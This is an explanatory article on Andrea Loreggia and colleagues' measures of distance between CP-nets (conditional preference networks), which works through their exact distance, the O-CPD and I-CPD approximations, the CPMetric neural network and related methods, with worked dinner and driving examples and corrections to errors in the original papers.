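# Andrea Loreggia's work on measuring distances between CP-nets

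## What is a CP-net, and what does it mean for two of them to be far apart?

A CP-net (conditional preference network) is a compact way to write down preferences that depend on circumstances, such as preferring red wine to white when the meal includes meat. In *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) defined the distance between two CP-nets as a number from 0 to 1 that rises with the disagreement between the two sets of preferences. Because this distance is hard to compute, they also devised two fast approximations. Their intended uses included measuring how far apart the preferences of a group's members are and checking whether someone's preferences stay close enough to a set of ethical priorities.

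The paper appeared at the 2018 AAMAS conference, a yearly meeting on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. Its authors were Andrea Loreggia of the University of Padova, Nicholas Mattei of IBM Research, Francesca Rossi of IBM Research and Padova, and K. Brent Venable of Tulane University and the research institute IHMC. Loreggia was then a postdoc at Padova. According to his biography in Rossi and Loreggia's *Preferences and Ethical Priorities* (2019), he worked there on embedding ethical principles in AI systems, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He is now an associate professor in the Department of Information Engineering at the University of Brescia, according to the university's seminar notice *Ripensare l’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026).

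### Features, parents and tables

The standard account of CP-nets comes from Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*. They were motivated by software that recommends or configures things for people. Such software needs to know what its users want, but most users lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to rank every option or put a number on it. Filling in a CP-net takes less effort. The user lists the aspects of the decision that can vary, called features, and the values each can take (two each from here on). For each feature, she names its parents, which are the other features that affect her preference about it. She then fills in a table giving the value she prefers for each combination of the parents' values.

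One of Boutilier and colleagues' examples is a dinner with three features. The diner prefers meat to fish as a main course, whatever the soup and wine. She does not want two fish courses in one meal, so her preference about soup depends on the main course. Her preference about wine depends on the soup.

| Feature | Parent | Table entries |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | meat over fish |
| Soup | main course | with meat: fish soup over vegetable soup; with fish: vegetable soup over fish soup |
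| Wine | soup | with fish soup: white over red; with vegetable soup: red over white |

Every entry applies only "all else being equal", usually written *ceteris paribus* in the literature. "Meat over fish" means that a dinner with meat is better than a dinner with fish that has the same soup and wine, not that every dinner with meat is better than every dinner with fish. Boutilier and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife while they were shopping for furniture that a round table is better than a square one. He was comparing tables of similar height, wood and price. Most everyday statements of preference seem to work the same way.

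The condition makes each entry easy to agree to, but also weak. If someone prefers a large flat to a small one and a central flat to a remote one, we still don't know whether she would take a large remote flat over a small central one.

### From the tables to an order of outcomes

An outcome is a complete choice, with one value for every feature. The dinner has eight outcomes, and its five table entries are enough to rank nearly all of them against each other through worsening flips. A worsening flip changes one feature of an outcome to the value that the feature's table marks as less preferred, given the current values of its parents, and leaves every other feature the same. The new outcome is worse than the old one. If a chain of worsening flips leads from one outcome to another, the first is better than the second, even when the two differ in several features and no single table entry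 compares them.

Start from meat, fish soup and white wine, the diner's favourite. Changing the wine to red makes the dinner worse, because white goes with fish soup. Changing the soup to vegetable makes it worse again, because she wants fish soup with meat. The dinner is now meat, vegetable soup and red wine, and from here two different flips are open. The wine can go to white, or the main course can go to fish. Both changes make the dinner worse, but no chain of worsening flips connects the two results in either direction. The CP-net therefore leaves this pair incomparable:

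- meat, vegetable soup, white wine
- fish, vegetable soup, red wine

Together, all such chains define the CP-net's induced order. This is a partial order because it may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. In the dinner example, it ranks 27 of the 28 pairs.

The two dinners are incomparable because the diner's tables do not contain enough information to rank them, not because she finds them equally good. She may well have a firm preference between them. Boutilier and colleagues explain this using complete rankings. Some rankings that respect every table entry place the first dinner higher, and others place the second higher. The CP-net ranks a pair only when all such rankings agree.

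The tables also make going against the preference on a parent worse than going against the preference on its child, which the diner may not have noticed when she filled them in. If we leave out the main course and she simply prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, with the wine depending on the soup as before, then fish soup with the wrong wine still beats vegetable soup with the right one. Boutilier and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, since nobody entered any weights and the priority follows from the "all else being equal" reading alone. But the CP-net does not determine which dinner is worse in the incomparable pair above, where the first goes against two lower preferences (soup and wine) and the second goes against one higher preference (main course).

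### Small tables, very large orders

With m two-valued features there are 2^m outcomes, so each additional feature doubles their number. The tables grow much more slowly as long as each feature has few parents. Suppose a decision has 20 features and no feature has more than three parents. Then no table needs more than eight entries, and the whole CP-net has at most 160. Its induced order covers 1,048,576 outcomes, which form about 550 billion pairs. This is the sense in which the order can be exponentially larger than the CP-net behind it. (The saving disappears if a feature depends on most of the others, because the size of a table doubles with every parent.)

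Some questions about the order can still be answered from the tables alone. The easiest is which outcome is best, provided the dependencies contain no cycle, meaning that no feature depends on itself through a chain of others. Without cycles, at least one feature has no parents. A sweep through the features starts there and assigns the preferred value. It then moves to a feature whose parents all have values, uses the matching table entry, and repeats this step until every feature has a value. The sweep visits each feature once and always ends at the single best outcome. It also works when some values are already fixed. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the sweep starts from fish and gives vegetable soup and then red wine, the best dinner still available. When cycles are allowed, some CP-nets contain contradictory preferences, and finding a best outcome is NP-hard in general. Loreggia and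 colleagues assume throughout that there are no cycles and that every parent listed in a CP-net makes a difference.

Comparing two given outcomes is harder, even without cycles, because it means searching for a chain of flips from one to the other, and a wrong flip can make the target unreachable. Boutilier and colleagues show this with an example about clothes. Someone prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers, and prefers a red shirt when the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt when they don't. To show that a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt (the target) is better than a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt, we start from the second outfit and make one improvement at a time. Changing the trousers to black is an improvement, but we then can't reach the target, because it has white trousers and changing them back would make the outfit worse.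 If we change the jacket to black instead, the jacket and trousers no longer match, so changing the shirt to white is also an improvement, and it gives us the target.

With three features, it is easy to try every route. For larger CP-nets, the difficulty depends on how the features depend on one another. When every feature has at most one parent, Boutilier and colleagues give a method whose running time grows with the square of the number of features. When features may have several parents, the problem can become NP-complete, even if the number of parents stays below a small constant and at most one directed path joins any two features. No known method solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time. If the number of parents has no limit, the chain of flips can be exponentially long.

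### The exact distance

Loreggia and his co-authors compare two CP-nets by the orders they induce, rather than by counting the entries that differ between their tables. In *CPMetric* (2018), a follow-up by the same four people, they explain that a difference in a single statement or dependency is superficial, and that the distance between the resulting orders is what matters.

They build on the Kendall tau distance, a measure from 1938 for two complete rankings of the same items. It goes through all pairs of items and counts those that the two rankings put in opposite order. Induced orders have gaps, so the definition also needs a rule for pairs that one order ranks and the other does not. Following work by Ronald Fagin and colleagues on incomplete rankings, Loreggia and colleagues introduce a penalty p for that case. Each pair of outcomes then contributes as follows:

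- 0 if both orders rank the pair the same way, or if both leave it incomparable;
- 1 if the orders rank it in opposite ways;
- p if one order ranks it and the other leaves it incomparable, where p is at least 0.5 and less than 1.

The sum of these contributions depends on how many outcomes there are, so they divide it by the number of pairs that at least one of the two orders ranks. Write a for the number of pairs on which the orders agree about the ranking, r for the number they reverse, and s for the number that only one of them ranks. The exact distance, which the paper abbreviates to KTD, is then

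(r + p × s) / (a + r + s).

The formula leaves out pairs that neither order ranks. The distance is 0 when the two induced orders are identical, and 1 when the CP-nets have the same structure but every table entry is reversed.

The lower limit on p comes from the triangle inequality, which every distance in the mathematical sense (a metric) must satisfy. It requires that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. Consider a single pair of outcomes, x and y. Anna ranks x higher, Ben ranks y higher, and Carla leaves the two incomparable. Anna and Ben are at distance 1, and Carla is at distance p from each of them. The route from Anna to Ben through Carla has length 2p, so p must be at least 0.5. If p were 0.3, that route would have length 0.6, which is shorter than the direct distance of 1.

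The upper limit is more of a design choice. At p = 1, leaving a pair unranked would add as much to the distance as ranking it the opposite way, and Loreggia and colleagues want to distinguish the two cases. They add that excluding 1 lets them define a unique most distant CP-net for each CP-net, at least among those whose features fit one shared order.

### A driver and a community

In an invented example, a community and a driver each have preferences about three features of driving: whether to brake for animals, whether to go slowly or fast, and whether to take the main road or the side streets. Their preferences about each feature don't depend on the other features. Both prefer to go slowly and take the main road, but the community prefers to brake for animals and the driver prefers not to.

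There are eight outcomes, which form 28 pairs. Since the features are independent, an order ranks a pair only if one outcome is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. If each outcome is better on some feature, the two are incomparable.

Twelve pairs of outcomes differ in only one feature. The two orders rank the four pairs that differ in braking in opposite ways, and the eight that differ in speed or route in the same way.

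Another twelve pairs differ in two features. Four of these differ in speed and route. The two orders agree on two of the four, where one outcome is better on both features, and neither order ranks the other two. The remaining eight pairs differ in braking and one other feature, and exactly one of the two orders ranks each pair. For example, the community's order ranks braking at low speed above not braking at high speed on the same route, because the first is better on both features. The driver prefers the low speed but also prefers not to brake, so the two outcomes are incomparable in the driver's order.

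The last four pairs differ in all three features. The community's order ranks one of these pairs, the driver's order ranks a different one, and neither ranks the other two.

| Treatment of the pair | Pairs | Cost per pair at p = 0.5 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders rank it the same way | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The orders rank it in opposite ways | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Only one order ranks it | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
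| Neither order ranks it | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Of the pairs, 24 are ranked by at least one order, so the exact distance is (4 + 5)/24 = 0.375. More than half of that total comes from pairs that only one order ranks, which makes the distance sensitive to p. As p approaches 1, the distance rises towards 14/24, or about 0.583.

The driver and the community differ in one of three table entries. The soup-and-wine dinner also has three entries, one for soup and two for wine, and the effect of changing one on the distance depends on which entry it is. A guest who prefers vegetable soup but agrees with the diner about which wine goes with which soup reverses four of the six pairs, for a distance of about 0.667. A guest who shares the diner's preference for fish soup but wants white wine with either soup reverses one pair and leaves another incomparable, for a distance of 0.25 at p = 0.5.

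## How can the distance be computed without listing every outcome?

Computing the exact distance from its definition means checking every pair of outcomes. With ten features there are already 523,776 pairs, so Loreggia and colleagues look for formulas that use only the tables. They use a hardness result to justify approximating the distance, but that result covers less than they suggest.

### How hard is the exact distance?

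Proposition 3.2 of their paper states that no polynomial-time method can determine even whether the exact distance is zero unless P = NP, which would mean that every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. Most computer scientists doubt this. Since a distance of zero means that the induced orders are identical, the proof needs the claim that checking for identical orders is NP-complete. For this claim, it only cites *Verifying Preferential Equivalence and Subsumption via Model Checking* by Santhanam, Basu and Honavar (2013).

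Santhanam and colleagues, however, deal with sets of "all else being equal" statements in general, which include CP-nets but also several looser languages, where the conditions of different statements may overlap or leave cases out. Fargier and Mengin (2021) found in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* that this looseness makes it much harder to test whether two sets induce the same order. The test takes polynomial time for CP-nets with full tables, but it is coNP-hard for looser sets (at least as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true), even with two-valued features and no cycles.

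Looser sets of rules are harder to handle because people can describe the same circumstances in many ways. One person may write "red if there is meat" and "red if there is fish soup", and another may write a longer list of conditions that means the same. Nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether two such lists cover the same dinners. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) shows that it is coNP-complete even to decide whether a set of rules is a proper CP-net, with exactly one preference for every case.

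Loreggia and colleagues assume full tables, no cycles and no redundant parents, so two CP-nets induce the same order only if their tables are identical, as they state elsewhere in the paper. For example, the entry "white over red with fish soup" ranks every pair of dinners that have fish soup and differ only in the wine, so a CP-net with the opposite entry ranks all those pairs the other way. If wine depends on soup in only one of the CP-nets, at least one wine preference must differ too, because the soup changes the wine preference in that CP-net but not in the other. Comparing the tables entry by entry is therefore a quick way to check whether two CP-nets induce the same order, and Proposition 3.2 does not hold for the CP-nets they consider.

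Computing the distance may still be hard. Loreggia and colleagues only conjecture that it is, and no one seems to have proved it since. The conjecture is plausible because the distance depends on whether each CP-net ranks each pair of outcomes, and deciding this for even one pair can be NP-complete. But the distance is a total over all pairs, and a total can sometimes be found without settling each case. Fargier and Mengin have results on a more closely related problem, counting the outcomes that are better than a given one. This is PSPACE-hard (probably harder than NP-complete) for sets of statements that may contain cycles, and easy for lexicographic preference trees, which rank outcomes much as a dictionary orders words. Acyclic CP-nets lie between these two cases.

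Loreggia and colleagues also expect hardness for O-legal CP-nets, which fit one shared order O of the features, with no feature depending on a later one. They start from a theorem by Boutilier and colleagues that comparing two outcomes is NP-complete when the number of directed paths between any two features is polynomially bounded. They then say, mistakenly, that a shared order leaves at most n − 2 paths between two of n features. If each feature depends on the two before it, 55 paths lead from the first of ten features to the last, instead of the eight their limit would allow, and the number grows exponentially with n. Every acyclic CP-net fits some order, so having one does not limit the paths in this way.

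The problem is still NP-hard despite the mistake, because comparing outcomes is NP-hard even with at most one path between any two features. But the mistake means the problem could be harder than NP, a question that Boutilier and colleagues left open for acyclic CP-nets in general.

### O-CPD: rank everything, then count

O-CPD (O-legal CP-net distance) fills the gaps in the induced orders by using, for each CP-net, a complete ranking of the outcomes that respects every table entry. It then counts the pairs of outcomes that appear in opposite order in the two rankings.

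Outcomes are ranked by one feature at a time, in the shared order O. All outcomes with the preferred value of the first feature come before all the others. Each half is then sorted by the second feature, using the entry that matches the value of the first, and the remaining features are handled the same way. Boutilier and colleagues used this construction to prove that the entries of an acyclic CP-net never contradict one another. In the three-course dinner example, the ranking places the meal of meat, vegetable soup and white wine above the meal of fish, vegetable soup and red wine, the only pair that the diner's tables did not order.

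Each complete ranking contains 2^m outcomes, but the calculation doesn't require listing them. It starts by giving each feature the same parents in both CP-nets. If wine depends on soup for the diner but not for her guest, the guest's wine table gets two entries instead of one, with the same preference in both. This doesn't change the guest's induced order.

Any two outcomes have a first feature in O on which they differ. Its parents all come earlier in O, so the outcomes agree on them, and a single table entry determines which outcome ranks higher. The same entry applies in both CP-nets because the feature now has the same parents in both. The two rankings therefore order the pair differently exactly when the CP-nets differ on that entry.

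It remains to count the pairs that depend on each entry. Suppose the feature has k parents, and f of the m features come after it in O. Then m − 1 − f features come before it. The entry fixes k of these, which leaves 2^(m − 1 − f − k) ways to set the rest, and both outcomes must share that setting. The later features are free to take any values, independently in the two outcomes, which gives 2^f possibilities for each. The number of pairs is

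2^(m − 1 − f − k) × 2^f × 2^f = 2^(f + m − 1 − k).

O-CPD adds this number for every entry on which the CP-nets differ and divides the sum by 2^(m − 1) × (2^m − 1), the number of pairs of outcomes. Since the order of each pair depends on exactly one entry, the result is the exact Kendall tau distance between the two complete rankings. It can differ from the exact distance between the CP-nets only because of pairs that are incomparable in at least one of the induced orders.

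The driver and the community differ only about braking for animals, and none of their three features has parents, so O-CPD can use any order of the features. If braking comes first, two features follow it, and the entry for braking accounts for 2^4 = 16 of the 28 pairs of outcomes, so O-CPD is 0.571. O-CPD falls to 8/28, or 0.286, if braking comes second, and to 4/28, or 0.143, if it comes last. The exact distance is 0.375 for every order.

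Loreggia and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the order O, and add that a difference on the first feature always makes O-CPD at least 0.5. The order's effect grows quickly with the number of features. With ten independent features, reversing a single preference gives a distance of 512/1,023 if its feature comes first and 1/1,023 if it comes last. Dependencies may fix part of the order, but someone has to choose the rest, and that choice can affect the distance more than the preferences in the tables do.

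For a fixed O, O-CPD is a metric. It inherits the triangle inequality from the Kendall tau distance, and two different CP-nets never produce the same ranking, because every entry determines the order of at least one pair.

Complete rankings also remove the need for a shared order of importance among features. Li and Kazimipour (2018), in *An Efficient Algorithm to Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees*, count disagreements efficiently even when two people rank the features' importance differently. This suggests that the exact distance between CP-nets is hard to compute more because the induced orders leave some pairs of outcomes unranked than because there are many outcomes.

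### I-CPD: no shared order

In *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018) call the assumption of a shared order quite restrictive. If one guest chooses the wine to suit the main course and another chooses the main course to suit the wine, no order fits both. I-CPD (induced CP-net distance) drops the assumption. Giving both guests' CP-nets the same parents now creates a cycle, since the wine and the main course become parents of each other. Loreggia and colleagues consider this harmless, because the longer tables mean the same as the originals and are used only to line up the entries.

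I-CPD starts from pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature. An entry for a feature with k parents ranks 2^(m − 1 − k) such pairs, one for each setting of the remaining features. Reversing the entry reverses them all. It can also affect pairs that the CP-net ranks only through a chain of flips, and I-CPD allows for some of these with a factor of 2^s, where s is the number of features that depend directly on this one. Each differing entry adds

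2^(m − 1 − k + s).

In the soup-and-wine dinner, the soup entry directly ranks two pairs of dinners, each pair sharing the same wine. Wine depends on soup, so s is 1 and the count doubles to four, adding the two pairs in which the wine also differs. The diner prefers the fish soup in all four. In the three-course dinner, the weights add up to 20, but the induced order ranks 27 pairs. The seven uncounted pairs differ in both main course and wine, and wine depends on the main course only indirectly, through the soup.

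The sum then needs a divisor that makes the distance 1 when every entry is reversed. The divisor printed in the paper has one term for each feature, but the numerator has one for each entry. For the soup-and-wine dinner, the printed divisor is 4 + 1 = 5. Reversing all three entries gives 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, for a distance of 1.2. The divisor must also have one term for each entry, and the values below use this correction. For the driver and the community, the braking entry adds 4 out of a possible 12, so I-CPD is 1/3.

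| CP-nets compared | Exact distance (p = 0.5) | O-CPD | I-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and community | 0.375 | 0.143, 0.286 or 0.571, depending on O | 0.333 |
| Diner and a guest who prefers vegetable soup | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Diner and a guest who wants white wine with either soup | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

In the second row, both induced orders are complete, so O-CPD has no incomparable pairs to rank and must equal the exact distance. In the last row, the guest's order leaves one pair incomparable. O-CPD ranks that pair as the diner does and adds nothing for it, whereas the exact distance adds a penalty of 0.5.

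### Is I-CPD a metric?

Theorem 3.8 states that I-CPD is a metric. Loreggia and colleagues omit the proof to save space, saying it resembles the one for O-CPD. A counterexample with two features, checked by hand, shows that the theorem is false. In it, three people all prefer fish soup to vegetable soup. One guest wants white wine with either soup, another wants red with either, and the diner wants white with fish soup and red with vegetable soup.

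- The diner and the white-wine guest differ on one entry, the wine with vegetable soup. It adds 1 out of a possible 6, so I-CPD is 1/6.
- The diner and the red-wine guest differ on the wine with fish soup, and I-CPD is again 1/6.
- For the two guests, wine does not depend on soup at all. Each has one entry for soup and one for wine, each worth 2. They differ on wine, so I-CPD is 2/4 = 1/2.

Going from one guest to the other through the diner gives 1/3, which is shorter than the direct distance of 1/2, so the triangle inequality fails. It also fails with the divisor as printed, since 1/5 + 1/5 is less than 1/2. The exact distances are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which satisfy it with equality. Under I-CPD, if A is within 0.1 of B and B is within 0.1 of C, A may still be more than 0.2 from C.

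The inequality fails because the weight of an entry depends on which two CP-nets are being compared. The soup entry makes up four sixths of the total in any comparison with the diner, but only half in the comparison between the two guests. One remedy is to give each variable the same parents in every CP-net in a group before comparing any of them, which reduces the distance between the guests to 1/3. But then the distance between two people depends on who else is in the group.

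Another remedy is to leave out the factor 2^s. *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets* (2023) does this, measuring disagreement by counting only pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature. Every CP-net over the same features ranks all of those pairs, so the triangle inequality holds. Dividing by the number of such pairs makes the three distances 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The drawback is that the measure omits every pair that differs in two or more features.

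### How fast is "polynomial"?

According to the paper's abstract, both approximations take time polynomial in the number of features. This is true only if the number of parents is limited, because both formulas have to check every table entry, and a feature that depends on 19 others has 524,288 of them. The running time is polynomial in the size of the tables, even after the step that matches up the parents. That step makes each table at most as large as the product of the two original sizes. For example, if a feature has five parents in one CP-net and five different ones in the other, two tables of 32 entries become two of 1,024.

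### Justifying a voting rule

Loreggia and colleagues also use O-CPD to justify sequential plurality voting, in which a group settles the features one at a time in the shared order and each member votes according to her table, given the values already chosen. They want to show that the winner is also the best outcome in the nearest group, by total O-CPD, whose members agree. This works if agreement means having identical CP-nets, because the nearest common CP-net follows the majority on every entry. They claim the same for groups whose members share only a best outcome, but an invented dinner for eleven is a counterexample. The guests split 6 to 5 for meat over fish and, if there is meat, 6 to 5 for red wine over white. If there is fish, all eleven want white. Sequential voting selects meat and red wine. Making that everyone's favourite means changing five main-course entries, worth four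 pairs each, and five wine entries, worth one pair each, for a total of 25. Making fish and white wine everyone's favourite takes six main-course changes, for a total of 24. Another theorem covers agreement by a majority on the best outcome, but its proof assumes that the group already has such a majority. More recently, Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025) look for a collective CP-net instead of a single winner. In *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets*, they prove that a simple, fast method comes within a factor of 4/3 of the best possible one for a class that includes all tree-shaped CP-nets.

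## How accurate are the fast methods, and what are the alternatives?

### Where O-CPD's error comes from

O-CPD differs from the exact distance only on pairs of outcomes that at least one of the two CP-nets leaves incomparable. For a pair that only one CP-net ranks, O-CPD adds 0 or 1 instead of the penalty p. For a pair that neither ranks, it may add 1 instead of 0, and unlike the exact distance, it includes the pair in its divisor.

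The error can be large, as the example of the driver and the community shows. When braking comes first in the shared order, O-CPD counts 16 disagreements: the 4 pairs that the two orders reverse, all 10 pairs that only one of them ranks, and 2 of the 4 pairs that neither ranks. The exact count at p = 0.5 is 9. The normalized O-CPD is 0.571, which is 52% higher than the exact distance of 0.375. If braking comes last, O-CPD is 62% too low.

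Loreggia and colleagues bound the error by asking how many incomparable pairs a CP-net can have. The number is highest when no feature depends on another. One outcome then ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every feature, which leaves three possibilities for each feature: both outcomes have the preferred value, neither has it, or only the higher outcome has it. That makes 3^m combinations, of which 2^m compare an outcome with itself. The number of incomparable pairs is therefore

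2^(m − 1) × (2^m − 1) − (3^m − 2^m).

For three features this is 28 − 19 = 9. For nine features it is 111,645 of 130,816 pairs, or about 85%.

We can confirm that dependencies can't raise this number by counting how many others each outcome ranks above. If k of an outcome's features have the values their tables prefer, we can worsen any selection of them one at a time, changing children before their parents. Each change is a worsening flip because the feature's parents still have their old values. The outcome therefore ranks above at least 2^k − 1 others, and without dependencies it would rank above exactly that many. Dependencies also don't change how many outcomes have a given k, so they can't reduce the total number of ranked pairs.

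The formula in Theorem 4.4 of the 2018 paper is meant to give the same count but contains an error. It gives 15 for three features and 157 for four, although only 120 pairs exist for four features. For each outcome with i less preferred values, the formula counts the incomparable outcomes with more than i such values. Such an outcome must be better on some of those i features and worse on a larger number of the others. There are m − i other features, but the formula uses m − 1. Replacing m − 1 with m − i gives 9 and 55, which match the count above.

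At p = 0.5, O-CPD's count of disagreements can differ from the exact count by at most this number of pairs. With nine features, this bound allows an error almost as large as the whole range of possible distances. Loreggia and colleagues call their bounds very loose and rely on experiments instead.

### The 2018 experiments

The experiments used 1,000 random CP-nets for each size from two to nine features, generated by software that makes every CP-net of a given size equally likely. A feature could have any number of parents in the smaller CP-nets and at most five in those with seven or more features. The penalty p was 0.5 throughout.

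With nine features, computing the exact distance between two CP-nets took about 33 seconds, while the approximations took 27 milliseconds, which is about 1,200 times faster. For the smallest CP-nets, the exact distance was faster to compute, because O-CPD first has to give each feature the same parents in both CP-nets.

Loreggia and his colleagues tested accuracy by taking three CP-nets at a time and checking whether each method picked the same one of two as closer to the third as the exact distance did. Among CP-nets that fit a shared order, O-CPD gave the wrong answer in about 9% of cases and I-CPD in about 13%, compared with 50% for guessing. These rates changed little as the number of features grew. Both methods also did better than two simple baselines that compare the tables entry by entry and give every entry the same weight, which suggests that the weights in O-CPD and I-CPD capture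 something about the induced orders.

Loreggia and colleagues' experiments don't show that their approximation is "never more than 10% away from the true distance", as they write. The figure comes from averaging the signed percentage error, (exact − approximate)/exact, over many random pairs, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. In the driver example, the three possible positions of braking in the shared order give errors of −52%, +24% and +62%. Their signed average is 11%, but their average size is 46%.

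Individual errors can be larger still. If two people each have nine independent preferences and disagree on one, the exact distance is 0.258. O-CPD ranges from 0.002 to 0.501 depending on the shared order, and I-CPD is 0.111, less than half the exact distance.

Cases like this hardly ever occur in the experiments. Only 8 of the 488 possible CP-nets with three features have no dependencies. In larger CP-nets, a feature without parents has only two possible tables, while a feature with five parents has a table with 32 entries, which can be filled in billions of ways. A sample that makes all CP-nets equally likely therefore consists mostly of CP-nets with many dependencies. People's preferences probably have fewer, and Ali and colleagues cite the view that most user preferences don't depend on many other attributes. Loreggia and colleagues say that dependencies reduce the number of incomparable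 pairs, so the experiments may make the approximations look more accurate than they would be for real users. The experiments can't settle this because they used no real preference data, which Loreggia and colleagues say was lacking.

### CPMetric: learning the distance

In *CPMetric*, the same four researchers trained a neural network to predict the exact distance between two CP-nets. The network receives two matrices for each CP-net, one of which describes the dependency graph. The other has a row for each feature and a column for each setting of all the other features, and each cell holds the person's preferred value for that feature under that setting. The network has a siamese design, with one encoder for each CP-net. The encoders turn the matrices into shorter lists of numbers, and further layers combine the two lists into a predicted distance.

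The researchers used all 488 CP-nets that exist for three features and generated 1,000 random CP-nets for each size from four to seven features. They trained the neural network on pairs drawn from 90% of the CP-nets and tested it on pairs drawn from the rest, repeating this with ten different splits. With four or more features, each split gave about 800,000 training examples. Training the encoders beforehand to compress and reconstruct CP-nets made little difference to the predicted distances at the larger sizes.

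*CPMetric* gives the number of outcomes as the divisor for the exact distance. This must be a mistake, since the distance between the driver and the community would then be 9/8, which is greater than 1. The training distances lie between 0 and 1, so the network presumably learned the 2018 version of the distance.

In *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, a companion paper from 2019, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues tested the network on the "which is closer?" question. They consider answering this question necessary for checking an AI system's decisions against ethical values. The table shows both sets of results for the network whose encoders learned to compress a CP-net's graph and preference tables together.

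| Features | Mean absolute error, I-CPD | Mean absolute error, CPMetric | "Which is closer?" correct, I-CPD | "Which is closer?" correct, CPMetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.042 | 91.8% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 90.1% | 86.8% |
| 7 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 89.9% | 85.1% |

The mean absolute error is better evidence of accuracy than the 10% figure from 2018, because errors in opposite directions can't cancel in it. At p = 0.5, the average distance between random CP-nets is 0.5, because reversing every entry of one CP-net turns a distance d into 1 − d. At seven features, I-CPD is therefore off by about 7% of the average distance and CPMetric by about 5%. CPMetric is also over 30 times faster, taking 0.14 milliseconds per comparison against 4.65. But when the network only had to place the distance in one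 of ten equal intervals, its advantage in accuracy had almost disappeared by seven features, where its average error was 0.327 intervals against 0.334 for I-CPD.

CPMetric is closer to the exact distance on average than I-CPD, but it gives more wrong answers about which of two CP-nets is closer. Loreggia and colleagues suspect that the direction of the errors is responsible, though they did not test this. Suppose the true distances are 0.48 and 0.52. A method that overestimates both by 0.05 still gets the order right, while one that overestimates the first by 0.03 and underestimates the second by 0.03 gets it wrong, even though its errors are smaller. They also say that, as CP-nets grow, the two methods lose accuracy at about the same rate, but between four and seven features CPMetric loses almost seven percentage points and I-CPD loses three.

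The network's accuracy on small distances is a particular concern. Most random pairs lie near the middle of the scale, so the network has few examples near 0 or 1 to learn from, and an average over all pairs is a poor measure of its accuracy there. Training on a more balanced selection of pairs made the results much worse. The design also does not guarantee that CPMetric is a metric, because its predictions need not be symmetric, be zero for identical CP-nets or satisfy the triangle inequality.

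The network is also hard to scale up. It learns from exact distances, which the approximations were meant to avoid computing. At the speed measured in 2018, one machine would need about five months to compute them for all pairs of 900 CP-nets with nine features. The input also grows exponentially with the number of features. For a CP-net with 20 features, the second matrix has over ten million cells, even if the tables have no more than 160 entries. The researchers hoped that encoders trained on small CP-nets could help with larger ones, and left this to future work.

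### Asking for an order of importance

Li and Kazimipour avoid approximation by using lexicographic preference trees, in which every pair of outcomes is comparable. Each person ranks the features by importance, and this order can change with the values already chosen. The most important feature on which two outcomes differ determines which one the person prefers.

In one of their examples, a traveller choosing a flight cares most about departing early, then about flying by day, and then about having a stopover. Another cares most about flying by night. Among day flights, she then prefers to leave just in time, and among night flights, to avoid a stopover. The two can disagree about a pair of flights because they want different values of the same feature or because they decide by different features. For example, between a day flight on an early date and a night flight on a later date, the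 first traveller chooses by date and the second by time of day.

Their algorithm, LpDis, compares each node of one tree with the nodes of the other and calculates how many pairs of outcomes the two nodes rank in opposite ways. It never lists the outcomes. For the two travellers, the total is 20 of 28 pairs. The running time grows with the product of the two tree sizes. Comparing random trees with 20 features took about 15 seconds on average, while checking every pair was impractical beyond 11 features. But the trees can become exponentially large if the order of importance keeps changing from branch to branch. Comparing trees with 50 features took about 25 seconds when the number of nodes and parents was limited.

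O-CPD's complete rankings are a special case of such trees, in which the order of importance is the same for everyone and on every branch. LpDis uses the order that each person has stated, so its result is exact for their preferences, while O-CPD imposes an order that they may never have considered. But LpDis requires people to provide more information than a CP-net does, and it doesn't let them leave two outcomes unranked. Li and Kazimipour leave incomplete trees to future work.

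### Counting only one-feature changes

Other researchers keep CP-nets but count only pairs of outcomes that differ in a single feature, which a CP-net never leaves incomparable.

Alkhiri and Mouhoub's *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (2022) uses these pairs to compare people whose choices are subject to constraints, such as a budget. Their measure is the share of one-feature pairs that both CP-nets rank the same way, so 1 means identical preferences. In their worked example, they divide the 2 differing pairs by 12 and report 0.167, but by their formula the result should be 10/12, or 0.833. The two CP-nets must have the same dependencies and constraints.

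The constraints don't affect the count, though. In one of their examples, a diner must have beef and salad, so she can choose only between red and white wine. If two diners disagree only about which wine they prefer with that meal, they disagree on the only decision they can make, but the measure still gives them a similarity of 11/12. Alkhiri and Mouhoub also propose comparing only the best feasible outcomes, by counting the features on which they differ. This takes the constraints into account, but it ignores the rest of both orders, and finding the best feasible outcomes is NP-hard.

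In *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets*, Ali, Yang, Zilles and others combine the CP-nets of a group using the swap disagreement, which is the number of pairs of outcomes differing in one feature on which two CP-nets disagree. They don't count all pairs because finding out how a CP-net ranks an arbitrary pair is NP-hard, and because it isn't obvious what counts as a disagreement when a CP-net leaves a pair unranked. The swap disagreement is I-CPD's sum without the factor 2^s, which makes it a metric.

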